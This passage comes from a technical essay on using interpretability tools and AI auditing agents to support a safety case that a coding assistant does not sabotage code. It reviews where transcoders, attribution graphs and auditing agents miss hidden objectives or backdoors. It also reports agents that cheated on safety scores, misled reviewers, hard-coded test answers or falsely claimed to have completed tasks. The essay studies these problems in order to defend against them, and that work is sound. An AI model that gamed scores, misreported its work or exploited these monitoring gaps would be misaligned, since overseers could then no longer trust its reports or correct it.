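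One proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which penalises a transcoder if its output responds differently from the original's to small changes in the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a way to discourage shortcuts, and Anthropic researchers discuss it in a preliminary note in the Transformer Circuits Thread. In the backdoor example, it would work if researchers applied it to the second MLP separately, because $y$ responds to $h$ and $\hat{y}$ doesn't. It wouldn't work if they compared only how the final outputs respond to $a$, $b$ and $c$, because those responses are identical over the normal range.

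### Interventions as a test of D6

The company would test D6, the doubt about a different computation, by changing a feature in the assistant and checking whether the replacement model predicts the effects of that change.

Ameisen and colleagues did this for every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the first feature. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the activity better.

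The way the researchers intervene almost guarantees that one feature's direct effect on the next will match the graph, so only the knock-on effects are a real test. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features to negative values to change the output. These choices are reasonable when exploring a model, but they make it easier to confirm a hypothesis. For a safety case, the company should choose the layers and intervention strengths in advance, and count only effects that are at least two steps away or on the assistant's output.

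Even a good overall result leaves more specific doubts about W2.

### Computation left in the error terms

The assistant's reasoning about sabotage might be mostly in the error terms. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study in which the interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Removing the error terms severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted circuits depended on error terms that people couldn't read.

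Ameisen and colleagues give an example closer to the company's problem. They scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

The company can test for this with pairs of prompts of the same length, one that leads to sabotage and one that leads to honest work. It would run the sabotage prompt with the error terms from the honest one. If the assistant stops sabotaging but still codes normally, the error terms contained something that the sabotage depended on. If the sabotage continues, the features and the remaining parts of the model are enough to produce at least this kind of sabotage, though attention could still be responsible for much of it.

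The company can also train one small classifier to recognise sabotage from the raw activity and another to recognise it from the features alone. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar comparison for harmful intent in users' requests in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Classifiers that used dictionary features did worse than those that used raw activity, especially on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

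DeepMind's result shows that a dictionary can lose information about intent that is easy to find in the raw activity. However, DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, and a classifier can do badly even when a relevant feature exists. The result also suggests running a classifier on the raw activity alongside the feature search. This classifier needs examples of the sabotage it is meant to detect, but it doesn't rely on W2.

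### Attention patterns that the graph takes for granted

Because researchers fix the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows little more than that Haiku answered "B" because it attended to option B. It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. They found many cases in which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

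A coding assistant could have the same problem. Suppose it reads 40 files and attends to the only one without tests. The graph for its next edit may show features for that file's contents, but not the assistant's search for a place where nobody would notice a vulnerability.

Interventions with fixed attention can't reveal whether a feature acts through attention, so the company should run each intervention twice, once with the attention patterns fixed and once with them free to change. A large difference between the results means the feature acts partly through attention, so the graph is missing part of its effect. If the results are the same, attention doesn't matter for that feature on that prompt, but the company still doesn't know what produced the original attention pattern.

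This defeater is more serious for a company that reads graphs than for one that searches recorded activity. In the multiple-choice example, further investigation found three features that responded to correct answers and played a crucial role that the graph hadn't explained. Because these features were active, a search of the recordings could have found them.

### A graph for one prompt

An attribution graph is valid only for the prompt it was built from, because the error terms and attention patterns differ from one prompt to the next. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their case studies show only that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. Neuronpedia presents joint replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, so the method has worked for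 people outside the team that developed it, but each graph still applies only to its own prompt.

Features can also be narrower than they look. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. If the company found a feature for "hide the change from reviewers" on one prompt, a different feature might be active instead on the next.

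The obvious test is to repeat an intervention on reworded versions of the prompt. Barez and colleagues propose a consistency score for this. If $s$ is the effect of the intervention on one version, the score for that prompt is

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

If switching off a feature lowers the probability of sabotage by 0.6 on half of the versions and has no effect on the rest, the score is $1 - 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. If the effect is the same on every version, the score is 1. Even a perfect score covers only rewordings of one task, so it isn't evidence about sabotage of other targets, such as backups.

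Lindsey and colleagues' study of poetry shows why this matters for W2. Before Haiku writes the second line of a couplet, features for possible rhyming words are often active, and changing these features changes the line. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Haiku may not have planned the line, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words, and the researchers couldn't tell which. The company faces the same ambiguity when its interpreter reports no suspicious activation.

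### Rare and adversarial inputs

Researchers train transcoders on large samples of mostly ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on such text might have learned a different function, and could fail on anything unusual. The scrambled malware request and the insistent user in the backdoor example are both unusual cases.

Two replications in other kinds of model suggest where replacement models first stop matching the original. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its later layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers at all positions. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to an image generator and replaces all 32 of its MLPs at once. On 512 prompts, the pictures kept their overall composition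 but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. That is a good result for most purposes, but it is less reassuring for sabotage, which can depend on a detail as small as one missing check in a long program.

The company can measure how well the replacement model fits the original on staged sabotage, strange formatting and deliberate attempts to confuse the replacement. It can also measure the error terms in every transcript it searches, which requires no labels or knowledge of what the sabotage looks like. If a transcript has unusually large error terms, the company shouldn't count its lack of suspicious activations as evidence of safety. Measuring the size of the error terms misses computation that is small but important, so this test works best together with the swap of error terms.

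### Pruning that removes what matters

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the nodes and arrows that most influence the next word. With Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the completeness score by about 20%. In one example, the default left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

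A feature with little influence on the next word can still matter later, as may happen when the assistant decides early in a function to leave out a check near the end. The graphs also omit inactive features by default. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Sabotage could likewise depend on suppressing a feature for caution, which an ordinary graph wouldn't show.

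To check a pruned graph, researchers can replace everything outside it with activity from a different prompt. If the behaviour survives, the graph is sufficient. If removing the graph's components stops the behaviour, they are also necessary. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. The unexplained part may include the unusual situations that a safety case is about.

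Even good results on these tests may not show that a circuit is faithful. Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which most connections are exactly zero, which makes the circuits easier to find. According to Barez and colleagues, these experiments confirmed that the circuits were both necessary and sufficient. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method produces unfaithful circuits. It warns against simply looking for the smallest circuit that performs the task.

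The invented company can mostly avoid this problem. Its measured claim is about recorded activations, so its script can search the complete recordings instead of pruned graphs. Pruning would be a serious defeater only if the company used graphs to choose which features to monitor.

### When partial fidelity is enough

W2 doesn't require a replacement model to capture everything that a frontier model computes, and no published one comes close. If the assistant reasons about sabotage in many places, the features can miss most of that reasoning as long as one feature is active somewhere.

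Lindsey and colleagues provide some support for this view. They studied a model organism that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. Their transcoder had been trained only on ordinary text, with no dialogues that showed the biased behaviour, yet it contained a feature for these biases. The feature was active in all 100 test dialogues but on only one of the same 100 questions without the dialogue format. When they suppressed this and related features in one dialogue, the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

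The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which goal to look for. The features also weren't the only cause of the model's behaviour. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the influence bypassed these features, probably because training had made recommending chocolate a habit. A coding assistant with a habit of weakening login checks might do so without reasoning about sabotage. W2 would still be true, but the company would need other evidence to rule out the habit.

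A partially faithful replacement model is also much more useful for showing that something is present than for showing that it is absent. If the company finds a suspicious feature and shows that switching it off stops the sabotage, it doesn't matter how much else the replacement model misses. But the company needs to show that the model did *not* reason about sabotage, and such reasoning could be in what the replacement model misses.

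Suppose that sabotage involves reasoning in 20 places, and that a feature captures it with probability 0.3 in each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 20 is $0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$, which is a good result for a replacement model that misses most of the reasoning. But some kinds of sabotage may have no feature anywhere. If $g$ is the probability of this, the chance of missing everything is

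$$g + 0.0008\,(1 - g).$$

With $g = 0.1$, that is about 0.101, almost all of it from the missing features. The company should therefore look for kinds of sabotage that the replacement model doesn't capture at all, since improving the fit on kinds it already captures would gain little.

The test for D5 estimates $g$ directly. If the company stages 30 different kinds of sabotage and all of them pass, the calculation used for the discarded labels gives a 95% upper bound on $g$ of $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or about 10%. This bound generously assumes that the 30 are a random sample of the kinds that could occur. The company must also repeat the comparison on the current version of the assistant, which would settle D7.

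With these results, the company could defend a narrower version of W2: if the assistant reasons about sabotage similar to the kinds staged, and the transcript's error terms are of normal size, then at least one feature for sabotage is active. High agreement on the next word would not have been enough to support even this.

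## Testing doubts about the interpreter's search and report

Even if the labels are accurate and the dictionary captures the assistant's reasoning, the interpreter can pass over a suspicious label or write a report that its own records don't support. W3 is the claim that it does neither. The company's evidence is a trial in which the interpreter found the planted flaw in several model organisms. In similar trials, auditing agents often failed, though mostly on tasks more open-ended than sorting labels.

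### How an auditing agent reaches a verdict

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* explains what individual components of a language model do. In each round it reviews the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chooses the next experiments, such as replacing a component's activity with activity from another prompt to see how the output changes. It stops when it writes a final hypothesis without choosing another experiment. On average this takes 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component.

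Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, add a more explicit test. Before their agent, HyVE, runs an experiment, it must write down which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent must propose another hypothesis.

The agent in *AuditBench* investigates a whole model. Its instructions are to identify a planted behaviour, so it knows one exists. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten candidates, and another model judges whether any is right.

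One of these agents stops when it is satisfied, and another stops when it has used up a budget. Neither rule depends on how much of the model is still unexamined.

### How often agents find a planted flaw

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. They then asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong, and three succeeded. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore gave the test to an agent, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like, and tested two other agents on related tasks.

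| Agent | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator, one run | Find the hidden goal in Marks and colleagues' model | 13% |
| The same, with findings from many runs combined | The same | 42% |
| Anthropic's evaluation agent | Build a test that separates models with a named behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | Bring out planted behaviours that nobody has named | 7 of 10 behaviours |
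| *AuditBench* agent, chat only | Name the planted behaviour in ten guesses | 35.5% |
| The same, with the best of the tools | The same | 58.0% |

The investigator's figures may overstate its ability, because Anthropic used the same game to develop it. The *AuditBench* agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model may well do better.

It isn't clear how much reading a model's internals helps. Anthropic found that interpretability tools, along with a tool for searching the training data, were key to winning the game. In *AuditBench*, however, the three best tools use a second model to write many varied prompts and don't read the tested model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Tools that use the internals helped on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions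 and had only mild training against confessing, but they lowered the success rate on models with stronger training against confessing.

### Why "nothing found" is harder to support

In one of Anthropic's examples, an investigator agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often. The agent then asked the model for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. Anyone who doubts this finding can send the model the same question, and this check doesn't depend on how the agent came up with the hypothesis or what else it overlooked.

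Nobody can check a report of "nothing found" in this way, because it depends on everything the agent did and didn't try. An agent that solves the game in 13% of runs usually fails to find the goal even when the model has one.

*AuditBench* doesn't measure negative findings. All 56 of its models have a planted behaviour, and the agent has to give ten guesses, so it can't declare a model clean. Anthropic's evaluation agent worked with models that had a particular behaviour and models that didn't, but the researchers told it which behaviour to test for. The invented company should therefore include models without a planted flaw in its trial and let the interpreter answer "nothing found". The company needs both the rate of missed flaws and the rate of false alarms to judge how far it can trust a clean verdict.

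### Searches that stop too early

The clearest evidence that agents give up too soon comes from research in general rather than from auditing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing time. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

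One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other had to design a detector that warns when a model's input data have changed. It considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector based on the model's internals could do better. A human author called this "a huge leap" because the agent had tried only a few signals. Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

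The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer. So the study doesn't establish how often an auditing agent would give up early. But the second agent's mistake is the one the company has to worry about. That agent tried a few ways of reading a model's internals and concluded that there was nothing to find. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated this task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending it all in just over two days and leaving little for a proper test of its best idea.

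Auditing agents have related problems. Anthropic's investigator tended to fixate on early hypotheses. In *AuditBench*, agents with a tool for having the model continue plain text never used it in two thirds of runs. They also failed to follow up on good evidence. For example, one model had learned to hard-code the answers to programming tests, and the dictionary showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the hard-coding.

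That last failure is close to D8, the doubt that the interpreter left a suspicious label off the shortlist. The company can reduce this doubt by having the interpreter answer the same question about every label and score each one from 0 to 100, instead of letting it explore the dictionary freely. A script then checks that all million labels have a score.

People should also read beyond the cutoff. If the shortlist holds the 400 highest-scoring labels, they read the next 400 as well. The cutoff was probably low enough if the suspicious labels are all near the top and the second 400 contain none, but it was too high if suspicious labels are still turning up at rank 395. This check wouldn't catch a label that the interpreter misjudged so badly that it ranked 700,000th, so the company still needs the second interpreter from another developer.

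### Results that change from run to run

An agent's findings depend on chance and on its tools. On one group of *AuditBench* models, a dictionary raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Giving the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, raised detection of a model that defers to users from 17 runs in 64 to 41. But the same summaries lowered detection from 60 runs to 37 for a model that withholds information to protect animals. A company that ran only one of these versions would be misled about what the agent can find.

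Repeating the search helps, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. If runs with a 13% success rate were independent and one success were enough, four of them would find the hidden goal with probability

$$1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43.$$

Anthropic reached 42% by combining the findings of "many" runs. If it combined more than about four, either the runs tended to fail together or the combining process didn't always select the right answer.

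The company should set the number of runs and the range of prompts in advance, keep every result, and follow up anything suspicious from any run. This produces more false alarms. If each run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one. That is acceptable for a safety case because people can investigate false alarms, but not a flaw that no run reported.

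The company must not repeat the search until it gets a clean result. Automated researchers have already cheated this way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, monitored 1,601 attempts by agents to improve a model's safety scores and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance.

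### Agents that find what they expect

Doubt D10 is that the interpreter may have learned about the planted flaws from documents. *Pitfalls* gives reasons to take this doubt seriously. Its agent seemed to do about as well as human experts on six published analyses of language models. But Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses, and could guess others from superficial clues. A version of the agent that received a fixed set of results and couldn't choose any experiments did about as well as the full agent.

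Khan and colleagues avoided this by testing HyVE on 84 small models built from known programs, so each has a right explanation that isn't in the literature. With the best language model for each measure, HyVE sorted 79% of components correctly into five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category, and correctly described 83% of the small models' tasks. Its detailed descriptions of components were weaker and scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger language models usually based their first hypotheses on the observations, and more of the failures came when they tried to test those hypotheses.

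Tools can also create expectations. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating. Agents that had read Petri's summaries started testing for self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never did. An interpreter could also expect to find nothing, for example because its instructions describe the assistant as a well-tested product.

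The company can use a placebo to check whether the interpreter's findings come from the recordings. It gives the interpreter the usual instructions and documents about a flawed model organism, but swaps in recordings from a harmless model. If the interpreter still reports the flaw, it didn't find that flaw in the recordings. The company can also do the reverse, pairing a harmless model's documents with the flawed model's recordings, to test whether the interpreter notices a flaw it has no reason to expect.

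### Reports that go beyond the logs

An agent's report can be wrong about its own work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge, which had been explicitly instructed to double-check, caught all five. The researchers found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

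Other evidence is less reassuring. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. An interpreter could face an impossible task without anyone knowing, for example if its tools can't detect the kind of reasoning it is looking for. Experiments also fail for ordinary reasons. In HyVE, 7% to 48% of attempts to run code ended in an error, depending on the language model. A reader can't tell from the statement "we tested for hidden goals and found none" whether the test ran or crashed.

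Chen and colleagues' experiment shows how to make such reports easier to check. Each agent describes its method before it sees any results, and the system freezes the description. A monitor rejects the method if the code does something materially different or the description omits an important detail. The invented company could do the same with its interpreter's search plan. It could also require every statement in the report to cite a log entry, have a script recompute the numbers, and list failed experiments next to successful ones.

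The monitors may also have missed some cheating. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as did the agents in the main experiments, so they may have shared the agents' blind spots. The 39 confirmed cases include only cheating that the monitors detected. In eight of those cases, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer that approves methods.

An interpreter might also misreport on purpose, and in that case a tidy record wouldn't resolve doubts about its report. The company's best protection is to rely as little as possible on the interpreter's own account of what it did.

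### Planted flaws and natural ones

Doubt D11 is that model organisms may be easier to diagnose than models whose flaws arose by accident. *AuditBench* gives a reason to think they are. Its models got their behaviours from narrow extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity. A flaw that emerged gradually over all of training might be spread more widely.

Even with planted flaws, the agent's success depends heavily on the training method used to plant them. *AuditBench* planted the same 14 behaviours in four ways. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Accidental flaws are in effect a fifth type, and nobody has measured the agent's success rate on them. The company should therefore report its interpreter's result for the hardest type, not the average.

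It should also check how many of its tests are independent. If an interpreter found the flaw in all 56 models, the calculation used for the discarded labels would put the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 5%. But the 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours. If the interpreter tends to find or miss a behaviour whichever way the researchers planted it, there are only 14 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 19%.

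Agents have found some flaws that nobody planted. When Anthropic used its agents on real models, the red-teaming agent brought out behaviours that the company later described in the Claude 4 system card. For example, two copies of the model, left to talk to each other, very often began to express spiritual bliss. These findings don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the agent missed.

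A company can get closer to such a rate by taking older models whose flaws were discovered only after release and checking whether the interpreter would have found those flaws. The interpreter's training data would have to end before anyone reported them. Otherwise, the interpreter could have read about them, and D10 would apply again.

### Why passing tests may not be enough

An argument known as automation collapse holds that even if the interpreter passes all these tests, the company can't rely on that record instead of understanding how the interpreter works. The argument was originally about plans in which AI systems invent ways of making other models safe and people judge these methods only by their experimental results, but it applies equally to an interpreter.

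Tests cover a limited number of cases, so to be confident about any other case, the company needs an argument that an interpreter that passed them would also be right about this assistant. The argument has to explain, for example, why the planted flaws resemble the real ones and why the interpreter didn't just learn what its testers reward. If people write that argument, they do much the same assurance work as they would for a procedure that people designed, and in this sense the automated method "collapses" into a human one. If the AI writes it, people have to be able to tell whether it is sound.

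One reply is that every test needs an argument of this kind, and sometimes the argument is trivial. People can read the code of the script that searches the recordings for marked features, and a few tests show that it works, but the argument is harder to make for an agent that decides for itself what to investigate. Supporters of the collapse argument accept that justifying a test could be easy in some cases. They also accept that a collapse isn't necessarily bad, since automation may still save a great deal of time. They advise asking whether a narrower process with more of its structure set by people, such as scoring every label on the same question, would do the same job.

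Another reply is that automated research already works, but the evidence comes from agents that had scores to improve. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, and the improvements carried over to benchmarks that the agents had never seen. Their best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to research without such scores. The agents were also changing how models behave, not explaining what happens inside them, and no benchmark can show the company whether its interpreter has overlooked something in a new model.

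Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute similarly argue that, when research is hard to check, even agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment. The assessment could be wrong even if every result is correct, because it might treat results that share an assumption as independent. For instance, ten clean reports from ten interpreters provide much less than ten times the evidence of one report if all the interpreters used the same dictionary.

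I find the collapse argument persuasive for open-ended searches and much weaker for narrow ones. 

The company should therefore shift as much of W3 as it can from the first kind to the second.

### What human reviewers can check

W4 is the claim that people recognise a sabotage feature when they read one. It is the most testable of the four side-claims, but there is little direct evidence for it.

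Two judges in Khan and colleagues' study agreed closely when they rated 68 of HyVE's explanations against the true ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for the descriptions of components and 0.96 for the descriptions of tasks. The company's reviewers, however, have no true explanations to compare with.

Even experts can be wrong about what part of a model does. Researchers had described one attention head in a small language model as attending to the previous word. The agent in *Pitfalls* didn't consistently find this pattern, so *Pitfalls* checked the head on 150 more passages. The previous word received the most attention in only 42% of them. A reviewer who trusted the published description would have marked the agent's doubts as an error.

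Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers were confident in rejecting the agents' papers, but they had spent months on the same questions. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections but mixed the serious ones with numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. This suggests that it is sensible to have a machine list possible problems and an expert decide which ones matter. It also suggests that a reviewer with an afternoon and no background in the question would do much worse than these experts.

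Bowkis and colleagues expect machine errors to be particularly hard for people to catch. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the surviving mistakes tend to be ones people overlook. Some won't resemble human mistakes, and the volume of material pressures reviewers to hurry. These claims have been argued rather than measured, but volume is already a practical problem. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found its seven behaviours by producing a large number of possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to read.

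For the 400 features, the company can measure W4 directly with the hidden sabotage features from the test for D12. If it hides 20 and the reviewers mark all 20, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is about 14%. To get the bound below 5%, the reviewers would have to mark all of 59 hidden features. About one in seven features on the list would then be hidden sabotage features, and reviewers would notice and become unusually suspicious, so the company should spread them over several rounds of review.

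## Deciding which doubts are settled

The invented company's tests will refute some defeaters and confirm others, and a few doubts, such as D11, may have no test that settles them. The company must then work out how these results affect its top claim. Assurance 2.0 has rules for this that are simple enough for software to apply.

### Three values and how they spread

Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim in a case one of three values. A claim is *true* if its argument is complete and unchallenged, *false* if something contradicts it, and *unsupported* if its argument is unfinished or under challenge. Defeaters make claims too, so they take the same values. The values start at the bottom of the tree and move up:

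- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, unless its author has declared it an assumption and justified it. In that case it is true.
- A measured claim is true if the evidence is there. The useful claim above it can be true, unsupported or false, depending on whether the evidence strongly favours it, says little, or counts against it.
- In every other block, the parent claim is true if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.
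- A false defeater has no effect. A true or unsupported defeater makes its target unsupported, however good the argument beneath the target is.

An uninvestigated doubt weakens the argument as much as one that turned out to be right. The team decides how to respond by looking at the defeater's own value. If the defeater is unsupported, somebody needs to investigate it. If it is true, the team has to change the argument, and perhaps the system.

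A true defeater makes its target unsupported and not false because many defeaters, such as D2, only weaken the support for their target.

The software treats every reasoning step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to a checkbox for each step, because a defeater records the reason for disagreeing. But a case nobody has challenged then gets the same values as one that has survived months of criticism, which makes this a poor default for steps that a machine performs. The company could reverse the default by attaching a defeater to every step the interpreter performed, so that the top claim stays unsupported until someone has looked at them all.

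### Why falsity doesn't move upwards

If one sabotage feature has a harmless label, W1 is false and the company's argument fails. Even so, the assistant may not have reasoned about sabotage.

Inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety is a bird, but Tweety may still be a bird without being a penguin. This is why a false subclaim or side-claim makes its parent unsupported rather than false. If the subclaims are equivalent to the parent, however, a false subclaim does make the parent false. The software can't detect this case because it doesn't interpret claims.

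How serious an "unsupported" verdict is depends on the wording of the top claim. If the claim is "the assistant is safe", the verdict means the company needs to do more work to find out whether that is true. If the claim is "this argument establishes that the assistant is safe", Bloomfield and colleagues say outsiders will read "unsupported" as "false". Someone deciding whether to deploy the assistant should probably read it that way too.

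### Exploratory and exact defeaters

Most defeaters are *exploratory*. They raise a doubt about some part of the argument, and once the team has refuted them, the argument continues as if they had never been there. An *exact* defeater is the negation of the claim it targets. It works as a step in the argument, because refuting it establishes that claim.

Assurance 2.0 can include an eliminative argument in an otherwise positive case. Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of a new electric light. The claim is that the light is OK, and the exact defeater is that it is faulty. The possible reasons, a faulty bulb, switch or wiring, go beneath the defeater. Any one of them would be enough to make the light faulty, so they are joined by "or", and the electrician has to refute them all.

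The company could argue for W1 in this way because D1 is the negation of W1. Under D1, it would list the ways labels can hide a sabotage feature, such as by being too broad, and try to refute each one.

One drawback is that the software ignores any other argument for a claim that has an exact defeater, so the label scores would no longer count towards W1. The published rules also seem to have a gap. An "or" step makes its parent true if the side-claim and at least one alternative are true, and otherwise leaves it unsupported. So if the company refuted every alternative, D1 would be unsupported rather than false, and W1 would be unsupported too. To make D1 false, the company has to argue that its list contains every way D1 could be true. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that reversing an implication needs this kind of justification. An eliminative argument therefore doesn't avoid the problem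 of incomplete lists. Also, when Bloomfield and colleagues published the rules in May 2024, their software didn't yet support reasoning with false claims.

### Defeaters of defeaters

A team can refute a defeater with another defeater, but this achieves nothing if the second defeater only restates the original claim. For example, a team might claim "the labels are right", raise the defeater "the labels are wrong", and answer it with "the labels are not wrong". A language model could extend such a chain to twenty levels, and the result might look like a thorough debate.

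A useful second-level defeater usually attacks a specific claim in the argument for the first-level defeater. Suppose a reviewer supports D2 with a log showing that the scorer model received the same passages as the interpreter. The company replies that it scored the final labels on new passages and that the log is from a trial run. This reply adds new information that the reviewer can check.

Partly refuting a defeater doesn't settle it. In a longer version of the light example, someone objects that the bulb, switch and wiring may work now but fail soon. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers the objection for the bulb. But nobody has examined how long the switch or wiring will last, so the defeater is still unsupported, and so is the claim that the light is OK. The sensible response is to revise the case to cover future failures too.

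### Four defeaters from the invented case

Suppose the company's top claim is that the assistant will not sabotage its code during the trial. The rest of the case is sound, and the company has dealt with eight of the twelve defeaters. The table uses invented results to show how each of the remaining four would affect the top claim on its own.

| Defeater | What the company finds | Value of the defeater | Side-claim | Top claim |
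|---|---|---|---|---|
| D9: the interpreter failed to report an activation | A script searches the recordings for the marked features and finds none active. | False (refuted) | W3 true | True |
| D7: the company tested the replacement model against an earlier version of the assistant | The log confirms it. The company repeats the comparison with the current version and gets the same result. | True (sustained), then false after the repair | W2 unsupported, then true | Unsupported, then true |
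| D12: reviewers fail to recognise a sabotage feature | They mark all 59 hidden features. The company accepts the doubt that remains. | Treated as false (accepted) | W4 true | True |
| D11: planted flaws are easier to find than accidental ones | Nobody has a good test. | Unsupported (open) | W3 unsupported | Unsupported |

After fixing the problem described in D7, the company can mark D7 as "addressed" and keep it as a comment, but this may confuse later readers because the argument it refers to has changed. Bloomfield and colleagues instead suggest rewriting the defeater's argument to show why D7 is false for the new version of the case. That seems better here, since D7 will come up again whenever the company fine-tunes the assistant.

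With all four results combined, the top claim is unsupported because of D11 alone. The company should also attach D11 to W1, W2 and W4, whose tests rely on staged sabotage, although this wouldn't change the top claim's value.

The company might try to avoid D11 by narrowing its claims to the kinds of sabotage it staged. It would then have to claim, at a higher step in the tree, that real sabotage would resemble the staged kind, and D11 would apply to that step.

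D12 and D9 have the same effect on the top claim, although the company refuted only D9. A reader who sees only "true" can't tell how many doubts the company refuted and how many it decided to accept. The numerical assessment of confidence is separate, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a new method for it.

### The same doubts in Goal Structuring Notation

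Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard for drawing safety arguments in which the claims are called goals. GSN can also record challenges, but it leaves more to its users. They draw a challenge as a special arrow to a goal or to another arrow, and they mark a refuted goal with a large X.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN has no equivalent of "unsupported" and no formal distinction between exploratory and exact defeaters. Under the GSN standard, experts judge how far the damage from a refuted goal spreads, though redrawing the argument is expected to be more common. Practitioners also decide whether to keep old challenges in the finished case. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rival system, which they designed, strikes the best balance.

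GSN's informal treatment has an advantage when a doubt is trivial, because an expert could look at it and move on. In Assurance 2.0, even an unexplained "I think there's something wrong here" makes the top claim unsupported, just as D11 does. But GSN would also let a company under pressure to release its assistant decide that D11 doesn't affect the top claim, perhaps without writing down why. For steps that an AI performs, Assurance 2.0's stricter rule is probably worth the inconvenience, because the company can get past D11 only by resolving it or accepting it on the record.

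### When a company may accept a doubt

To accept a residual doubt, the company must consider how likely it is to be wrong to do so and what the worst consequences would be. Bloomfield and Rushby require this combined risk to be below a threshold for concern. They sort residual risks into four levels:

- **Significant:** One doubt alone is above the threshold. The company can't accept it.
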